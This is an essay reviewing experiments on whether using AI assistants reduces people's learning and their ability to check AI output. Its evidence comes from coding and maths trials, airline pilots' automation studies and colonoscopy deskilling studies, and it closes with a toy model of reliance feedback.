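Suppose the recruit works out the disabled woman's claim by hand and wrongly does not deduct the taxi fares because of the woman's age. Her supervisor sends the claim back, and the recruit finds the exception in the manual and redoes the sum. She will probably think of disability the next time she sees a client under sixty. If the assistant had correctly told her to deduct the fares, the woman would have got the right amount sooner, but the recruit might never have noticed the exception.

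Memory research supports this. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages. Some students then read them again, while others wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, those who had reread remembered slightly more. After a week, the rereaders remembered 42% and the others 56%. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls obstacles of this kind "desirable difficulties" because they make people perform worse during practice but learn more. How well people do while they have AI is therefore a poor guide to what they are learning.

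Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, models skill as *z* = *L*(*e*, *a*), where *e* is the effort a person puts into practice and *a* is how much AI they use. The model assumes that using AI without effort builds no skill (*L*(0, *a*) = 0) and that AI makes effort more productive. If both are true, two people could hand in equally polished work and have learned very different amounts. The second assumption is much less certain than the first.

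### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. All of them used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, such as a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Then they all took a quiz without AI.

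The quiz asked people to find errors in Trio code, work out what code does, and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because engineers supervising AI have to read its code before approving it and debug it when it fails. They left out questions on writing code because a web search or an AI can easily correct syntax errors. The quiz was therefore much closer to a test of checking than most exams are.

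The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code, but the researchers had not planned this breakdown in advance. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions for the AI.

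Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and counted errors. The median person without AI ran into three, and the median person with AI ran into one. Many were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python gives a warning when a program sets up an operation and never waits for it to run. To fix that, a programmer has to understand how Trio handles such operations, which was on the quiz. People with AI ran into far fewer errors of this kind, and the researchers think that is a large part of why they learned less. This explanation fits the gap on debugging, but the researchers didn't vary how many errors people ran into, so it remains a plausible guess.

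They sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
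| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

These averages imply a score of about 51% for the whole AI group, and so about 66% for the group without AI. So the seven people who asked only about concepts seem to have learned roughly as much as people who had no AI. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers. Shen and Tamkin also paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could. People who expected to maintain the code later might have asked more questions. Several participants said afterwards they wished they had been more attentive.

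A coding agent edits the files itself, whereas a chat assistant leaves some of the work to the programmer. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variation on tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent and half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so no group worked without AI. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on twelve questions about their own code (d above 0.8). When everyone then added features with only the limited chatbot, the agent group did about as well as the chatbot group, despite starting from better code.

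With the agent, students who knew little about web development submitted code as accurate as the stronger students' but understood it less, so a teacher or employer couldn't have told the two groups apart from the finished page alone.

The students could accept or reject each edit the agent made. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who accepted them simply by typing their next request answered 62%. The first group knew more to begin with, yet still scored below the average for students who had written their own code. This is some evidence that students learn less from approving code than from writing it.

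The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the type that asked how the page would change if part of the code were altered. Predicting that seems closer to checking than remembering which of two equivalent snippets is in one's own file, so the loss of knowledge needed for checking may be smaller than the headline result. However, each student got only three such questions, and the exception could be due to chance.

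### Asking for answers and asking for hints

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on fifteen fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it the solutions, so people could get an answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had lost the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

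Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions, but such people could pass if they had the AI. The AI group kept 185 of its 191 members and the other group kept only 120 of 163, so the group without AI had probably lost more of its weakest members.

The second experiment replaced this rule with a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with people who had lost the AI solving 71% of the problems and the comparison group solving 77%. This gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not. In the third experiment, which used reading questions from SAT practice papers, both gaps were significant. People who had lost the AI solved 76% against 89%, and skipped 8% against 1%. They solved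 fewer problems in all three experiments, but the evidence that AI makes people give up comes from one flawed experiment and one fairly small one.

These experiments measured practice and willingness to try more than knowledge, since adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just worked through eleven or twelve similar problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong, so they had more recent practice. The people who had used AI may also have been annoyed at losing the sidebar, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. Willingness still matters for checking, because a caseworker who expects an instant answer may not open the manual.

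In the second experiment, people also said how they had used the AI. The 61% who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the group that never had AI. The remaining 12%, who had the AI but said they hadn't used it, solved 89%. The likeliest explanation is that people who were good at fractions ignored the AI, and the opening test of three one-step problems was too easy to show that they were better. People who asked for hints may likewise have been somewhat better than people who asked for answers, so their score is weak evidence that hints are harmless.

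Testing this requires researchers to control which learners get answers and which get hints. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023, with four ninety-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

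During practice, pupils with the open chatbot got grades 48% higher than pupils with textbooks, and pupils with the guided tutor 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, and the guided group scored about the same as those pupils.

This trial is the best single piece of evidence that the design of the AI matters, because pupils did not choose their own groups. But the guided tutor did less for learning than people sometimes suggest. Pupils more than doubled their practice grades with it, yet ended up knowing about as much as pupils with a textbook. The trial doesn't prove why the tutor was safer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that they randomised which tool people used rather than how they thought while using it. The two chatbots also differed in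 more than whether they gave answers, because the tutor's hints came from teachers.

### Years of practice and first jobs

None of these experiments lasted longer than a term. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably produce: more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries after a failure. After ChatGPT appeared, ordinary users improved less the more closely their practice fitted this pattern. A difference of one standard deviation in fit went with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300.

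Among users who had qualified for international contests that ban AI, there was no clear link. Among those who took up the sport after AI coding tools arrived, contestants who had moved further towards the pattern were on university teams that solved slightly more problems at supervised finals. Yao suggests that people who let AI do their practice rarely qualify, so the remaining contestants are those who practise with it.

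The data for this are weak, though it would fit the trials. The pattern didn't spread in step with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and newer users differed most from older ones on hard problems, where AI was least likely to help, so something other than AI may explain much of it. The gap between the two groups also nearly disappears under the least favourable assumptions about who dropped out. The small size of the effect, about 6% of the average gain, is perhaps the most useful finding.

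*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with thirteen interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most said they used AI for work they could check and avoided it where they couldn't judge the result. If that is typical, newcomers rely on AI less where they know less, which would contradict the fourth step of the argument. But one let AI write a business rule he didn't understand for a financial client, who noticed the error, and the team had to undo the work. Nearly all the interviewees thought AI made people dependent, though nearly all said they hadn't become dependent themselves.

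Many also felt they were learning less deeply. One said that what AI taught was "much more forgettable than what I'd learn if I made a mistake". Twelve of the thirteen now asked senior colleagues about design and business rules rather than how to write something. These questions may be better, but a senior colleague who never hears the basic ones has fewer chances to discover what a newcomer doesn't understand.

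### Trials in which AI helped

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, ran a far larger trial, with 7,200 students in applied science and mathematics courses over three semesters. The researchers helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their own classes, such as a coach that answers with questions, or a simulation in which students interview an AI playing a character. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, and compared each class's exam results with its results in earlier years.

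Scores on exams taken without AI, usually on paper and under supervision, improved by 0.32 standard deviations when the analysis counted students and by 0.26 when it counted classes. The typical school intervention tested in a randomised trial raises scores by about 0.10. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.51 for the class figure, and the trial can't show which designs worked. Students in the comparison classes could presumably use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial compared AI that an instructor had built for teaching with whatever students were already doing. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Turkish trial, so rival research groups don't explain the contrast in results.

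AI can help learners without any special design. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical subject such as carbon capture and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap that large would arise about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. Essays they wrote that week without AI were also somewhat better.

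More students in the ChatGPT group broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the early gain. Nobody broke them in the second session. Both groups spent the same time learning, which may explain why the results differ from those of Melumad and Yun's experiments, in which people who read AI summaries stopped sooner and gave thinner advice. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching.

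Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs and classed 61% of the students who used AI as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9% as having it do the work. That 9% handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. Across 14 other studies, the researchers found that AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. The Turkish result is therefore not typical, although many of those studies tested AI adapted for teaching.

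AI tutoring can match human tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent by a standard the researchers set in advance, a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors used only two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another trial, in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly a standard deviation on most measures.

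People can also learn while using AI at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service agents whose software suggested replies. It raised the number of problems they solved by about 15% on average, and novices gained most. Yao notes that when the system went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, so they had evidently retained something from using it. But a customer service agent often finds out within minutes whether a reply worked, which a caseworker rarely does. Faster handling also doesn't show that the agents were better at spotting a bad suggestion.

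David Autor and colleagues found more mixed results in a three-month trial with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better without it than those who had never had one. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think the assistant sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If so, an office that looked only at the average would miss the juniors who had stopped learning.

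### How much the trials can show

Most of the experiments that found harm were short. People in Liu and colleagues' study had AI for about ten minutes, and those in Shen and Tamkin's for about half an hour, but learning benefits law takes months. The longest randomised trial found a gain, but it tested AI that instructors had built to help people learn, so it doesn't show what a term with an ordinary chatbot would do. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies. That is mildly reassuring about relying on short studies, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

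Tests taken minutes after AI use could overstate or understate the lasting loss. If the fraction-solvers who lost their AI were only less warmed up, the gap would probably disappear by the next day. But the loss could also grow, since Roediger and Karpicke's students who studied the easier way, by rereading a text instead of being tested on it, were ahead after five minutes and behind after a week. The measured lead of the ChatGPT users at Middlebury fell by nearly half in a week, though the data are too noisy to be sure that it shrank. André Barcaui's 2025 trial, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT still did worse some time afterwards.

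Small studies tend to overestimate effects. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, the loss was 1.7 standard deviations, and in the main study it was less than half that. The gap in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments fell from 17 percentage points to 6 after they fixed the design. I expect a larger repeat of the Trio study to find a loss again, but a smaller one.

The studies mostly used old models. The Turkish pupils had GPT-4 and the Trio learners had GPT-4o, both well behind what people use now. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, but it compared only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Better AI could be a better tutor, but it could also replace more of the learner's practice. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need less from the user to reduce learning further, and the tic-tac-toe study is consistent with this.

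In nearly all these trials, as in the essay studies, researchers tested what people knew or could do rather than whether they would object to a false explanation. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest to testing the latter.

### AI, or being handed answers?

Most of the harm seems to come from AI giving learners the answers. The Turkish trial is the strongest evidence, because the same model harmed learning when it gave solutions but did little or no harm when it gave hints. The results for the Trio learners and the fraction-solvers point the same way, but self-selection weakens that evidence. Chess is an older example, where Yao cites research showing that players who trained with chess computers gained about 11 rating points a year. The computer served as the opponent, so players still had to think for themselves.

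The Middlebury result complicates this, because ordinary ChatGPT helped students there even though it gives answers to anyone who asks. The difference in tasks may be part of the explanation. The Turkish pupils could have the chatbot solve all their problems and be finished. The Middlebury students could have ChatGPT write their essay, but they had to learn about a subject, knew they would be tested on it without ChatGPT, and earned a chance of a prize for each right answer.

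AI is still part of the problem, because people often ask for answers when they can get them, as three in five of the fraction-solvers did. The students who used the coding agent rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group rated theirs, but still said they would rather use an agent for new tasks. A benefits office that counts closed files gives its recruits much the same incentives as the fraction-solvers had, whatever its training manual recommends. Whether better tools or rules could change that is a separate question.

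The benefits assistant also gives the recruit the reason for each answer, which the trials barely tested. If the reasons are enough to learn from, she could let the assistant do the claims and still pick up the rules. The nearest evidence is that the five Trio learners who had the AI write code and also asked it to explain scored at least as well as people without AI. But the AI group as a whole learned less than people without AI, even though 21 of the 25 members whose recordings Shen and Tamkin analysed asked for an explanation at some point.

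## Do experts lose the ability to check once AI does the work?

An experienced caseworker is better placed than a recruit to check the AI assistant's work, because she learned about the exception for disabled clients before the assistant arrived. She could still lose that ability as the AI does the work, which is called deskilling. Much of the evidence on experts who work alongside automation comes from airline pilots and from doctors who look for bowel cancer, and the doctors disagree about how to interpret their evidence.

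### Hand-flying lasts longer than the thinking behind it

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on what happens to trained skills when people stop using them. The main pattern, as Gan and Gan (2026) summarise it in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, is that people lose cognitive skills, and skills that demand accuracy, faster than physical ones. Working out a benefits claim is cognitive and demands accuracy, so that skill should fade fairly quickly. But Arthur and colleagues also found smaller losses on tests of recognition. A caseworker who reads the assistant's answer only has to recognise that it is wrong, so she might still be able to check claims after she has forgotten how to work them out, though recognition helps less when the answer leaves something out.

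Pilots show the same split between physical and cognitive skills. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

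Those pilots had stopped flying, but a caseworker with an assistant still handles claims all day. Modern airline pilots are more like her, because they fly regularly while computers do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

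The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer switched off. On the way in to the airport, they did not miss significantly more of their assigned speeds and altitudes without these aids than with them. They struggled more in the busiest phase, when they broke off a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

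The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the navigation computer and asked them to find their way with radio beacons, which all of them had once learned to do but none had recently practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment and fly to the beacon. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

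Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then caused some. In two of the tests, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator gave a false reading while others in the cockpit stayed correct. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| False reading | Said something was wrong | Looked at other instruments | Worked out the fault | What followed |
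|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

This comes close to testing whether people check a machine, because the machine gave false information and the pilots had the means to find out. Nearly all of them noticed a problem. Yet in the first two tests about a third never looked at the correct instrument on the other side of the cockpit, and all five pilots who failed to look at another altimeter strayed from their altitude. Noticing a problem and investigating it seem to be separate skills, or at least separate habits. A caseworker could likewise feel uneasy about the assistant's answer on taxi fares and still not open the manual.

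The study can't show that automation caused any of this. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so pilots may always have handled such faults badly. The best evidence for a link to automation is that pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer flew it, and their skills had faded as a result. But some people may just be less attentive, with or without a computer.

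Two larger studies suggest that even hand-flying takes some practice to maintain. According to Gan and Gan, Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had recently flown. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. This fits Casner and colleagues' results if hand-flying gets worse without practice but rarely becomes dangerous. It also suggests that long experience doesn't protect a skill by itself, although pilots who practise more may have been better to begin with.

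A caseworker's job has no equivalent of hand-flying. Nearly all of it is the kind of thinking that the pilots lost.

### The Polish endoscopists

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible growths on the screen.

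The present dispute began with a Polish study at four centres that started using such a system at the end of 2021. The AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average.

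Before they had the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed a growth they would previously have found in about one patient in seventeen. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 11% to 47% lower). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

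Budzyń and colleagues explain this by saying that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking growths, and an earlier experiment on mammograms in which people detected less when they expected help from a computer. In a letter about their study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggested that endoscopists with AI wait for its markings instead of searching systematically.

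### What else changed in those months

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the four centres used the freed capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382 from the three months after, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were hurried or tired. But the study included only diagnostic colonoscopies, which partly replaced the suspended screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study.

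The analysis adjusted for changes in patients' age and sex, so I worry more about changes in why they came. The centres had no recorded reason for 35% of examinations before AI was introduced and 40% afterwards. If patients from the waiting list had milder complaints, they may have had fewer adenomas, and no statistical adjustment can correct for unrecorded reasons.

Critics also questioned how patients were chosen for AI. If doctors could turn it on for patients who seemed likely to have growths, the patients examined without it would have had fewer growths, and the detection rate in those examinations would have fallen with no loss of skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that Budzyń and colleagues don't make clear whether every patient's group was decided at random. Budzyń and colleagues do say that the processor switched on and off automatically for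 diagnostic patients too, so this is probably a smaller problem than the waiting lists. Zhou adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

I doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation, because the doctors' detection rate was also low when they used AI. In the later period they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% without it before it was introduced. Randomised trials generally find that AI raises the rate, by about eight percentage points in one meta-analysis. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because AI had already made the doctors in their comparison groups worse. They could be right, but a simpler possibility is that patients in early 2022 had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without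 AI.

The centres that started highest also fell furthest. One fell 12 points from 39.7%, while the two that began at about 22% fell much less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That can explain why some centres fell further than others, but it explains the overall fall only if the four centres together had a lucky autumn in 2021.

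Osmani's last objection matters most for checking. He doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Gan and Gan similarly distinguish a reviewer who defers to an aid from one whose skills have deteriorated. A doctor who looks less carefully on days without AI can start looking carefully again, but one who no longer recognises a flat, pale growth needs retraining. The Polish data can't distinguish the two. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the work as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the matter.

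### Three studies that found no loss

The contrary study with the most doctors comes from a single centre in Japan, which put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Those with detection rates of at least 25% before the centre introduced AI kept improving at unaided examinations over the three years, while those with lower rates stayed about the same.

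An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats this as reassuring, but notes that some of the study team had developed the AI. It also wrongly describes the Polish drop as worst among less experienced endoscopists, though all 19 were veterans. A bigger problem is that doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide some loss of skill.

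Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI had found more invasive cancers and more of the most abnormal adenomas. This suggested to them that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team confirmed that both differences were statistically significant but stressed that the numbers were small. The rate for the most abnormal adenomas was 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, though the counts were closer, at 79 and 72. There were 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, a difference that is harder to dismiss. Okumura's team answered that these cancers averaged two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. They may well be right, but that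 would mean the study did not match its patients as well as it needed to.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share barely changed, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Almost all of the remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

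Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, so their different results don't come from rival research groups. The Norwegian finding of "no deskilling" is less conclusive than it sounds, because for the experienced doctors the interval around the estimate includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Beginners may even learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists in Kraków, three trained with AI and three without. In their first 1,000 examinations alone, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%).

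The difference is less certain than the statistics for 6,000 patients suggest, because the study compares only three people with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one talented trainee could produce much of the gap. They had no figures for how the six performed during training, and the trainees had different mentors.

### Why the results differ

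| Study | Doctors | How they used AI | Growths found without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | On some days and not others, for three months | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | In half of the rooms, for three years | Did not fall, and rose among good detectors |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 less so | For one phase, then not at all | No significant change |
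| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 beginners | Three throughout training, three never | 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if not |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary. When Budzyń and colleagues measured them, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI makes doctors wait for a marker, the habit might carry over into days without AI and wear off within weeks. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the Japanese result, since those doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI.

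Differences in experience probably explain the Kraków result. Beginners are still learning what a growth looks like, while veterans already search well and can only keep that skill or lose it. When the AI marks a possible growth, the trainee has to decide whether it is real, and if she removes it, a laboratory identifies it. Orzeszko and colleagues think even false alarms may have taught trainees to look more closely. The recruit using the benefits assistant gets no feedback comparable to the laboratory's.

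These studies make it unlikely that a few months of using AI caused a large, lasting loss of skill in experienced endoscopists. The fall in the Polish study seems to be due to some mixture of different patients and less careful looking. But the Japanese doctors, who worked with AI for three years, still did many examinations without it. None of the studies followed doctors who had used AI for every examination for a decade, which is the situation where the argument implies they would lose their skill.

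### From finding growths to judging explanations

All four studies measured how well people do a task without the AI, but the argument depends on whether people get worse at catching the AI's mistakes while they are still using it.

For endoscopists, that task has two parts. They have to judge the spots the AI marks, some of which are harmless, and find the growths it misses. The second part is nearly the same as what the researchers measured, because the doctor has to search just as she would without AI. If the fall in detection in Poland reflects a real change in how doctors search, they would probably catch fewer of the AI's misses too. The caseworker has a similar problem with the missing exception for disabled clients. However, the detection rates for examinations with AI combine growths the AI marked with those only the doctor saw, so they don't show how often doctors caught a miss.

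Checking an explanation takes more judgment than checking a marker on a screen. Systems that place markers show the doctor where to look but give no reasons, so she never has to decide whether a reason is true. The patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' trial used a system that writes, which is closer to an assistant that explains. Senior lawyers later did better alone, but that result is about their own drafting and is little evidence of whether they would spot a false legal argument in someone else's draft.

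There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. The true count is a little higher, because work by Okumura, Orzeszko and Pedersen bears on the same question. Gan and Gan conclude that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation doesn't isolate the mechanism, because no study links a change in how much someone practises to their later ability to detect errors independently. They propose testing the same people repeatedly and comparing the results with records of the work those people still did themselves.

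The closest test of whether people can judge AI explanations involved students. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Teng and colleagues showed medical students misleading AI explanations. The students' diagnoses became less accurate than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. The paper also cites work in which people who relied more on AI were worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. Both results concern the ability to check AI, but the students were not yet experts, so their mistakes show how false explanations affect people who lack expertise. Only a study of experienced doctors could show whether they would become as easy to mislead after several years of reading an AI's reasons instead of working out their own.

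## When does reliance on AI feed on itself?

Suppose several years with the AI assistant make an experienced caseworker worse at judging claims. Even if the fourth step of the argument is true, and people who know less rely on AI more, she could keep getting worse as she relies on the AI more, get a little worse and stay there, or recover.

### How strongly reliance responds to skill

A toy model can show why. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no data. Let *S* be the caseworker's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for the best she could be, and let *r* be the share of her work that she gives to AI. Her skill next month is

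0.9 × *S* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*)

She keeps nine tenths of the skill she had, and the rest depends on how much of the work she did herself.

If the office fixes *r* at 0.4, her skill settles at 0.6, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6. For any fixed *r*, it settles at 1 − *r*. She has lost skill through lack of practice, but the loss doesn't feed on itself, because it doesn't increase her reliance.

Her reliance could instead depend on her skill. If she starts at 0.8 and follows the rule *r* = 1 − *S*², she gives AI 36% of her work, and her skill next month is 0.72 + 0.064 = 0.784. She then gives it 38.5%, and her skill falls to 0.767. If she follows *r* = 1 − √*S*, she gives AI only 10.6% at the start, and her skill rises to 0.72 + 0.089 = 0.809, then to 0.818 the month after.

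| Rule for reliance | Share given to AI at *S* = 0.8 | Skill after one, two and three months | Where skill ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.4, whatever her skill | 40% | 0.780, 0.762, 0.746 | 0.6 |
| *r* = 1 − *S* | 20% | 0.800, 0.800, 0.800 | Wherever it started |
| *r* = 1 − *S*² | 36% | 0.784, 0.767, 0.749 | 0, from any start below 1 |
| *r* = 1 − √*S* | 10.6% | 0.809, 0.818, 0.827 | 1, from any start above 0 |

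Under each of the last three rules, a less skilled person gives more work to AI, so the fourth step holds in all of them, but only one produces a spiral. To keep a skill of 0.8, the caseworker has to do 80% of the work herself. Her skill sinks if she does less and recovers if she does more. When it slips from 0.8 to 0.7, the share she can safely hand over rises by 10 points, from 20% to 30%. Her reliance rises by 15 points, to 51%, under the sinking rule, but by only 6 points, to 16%, under the recovering rule.

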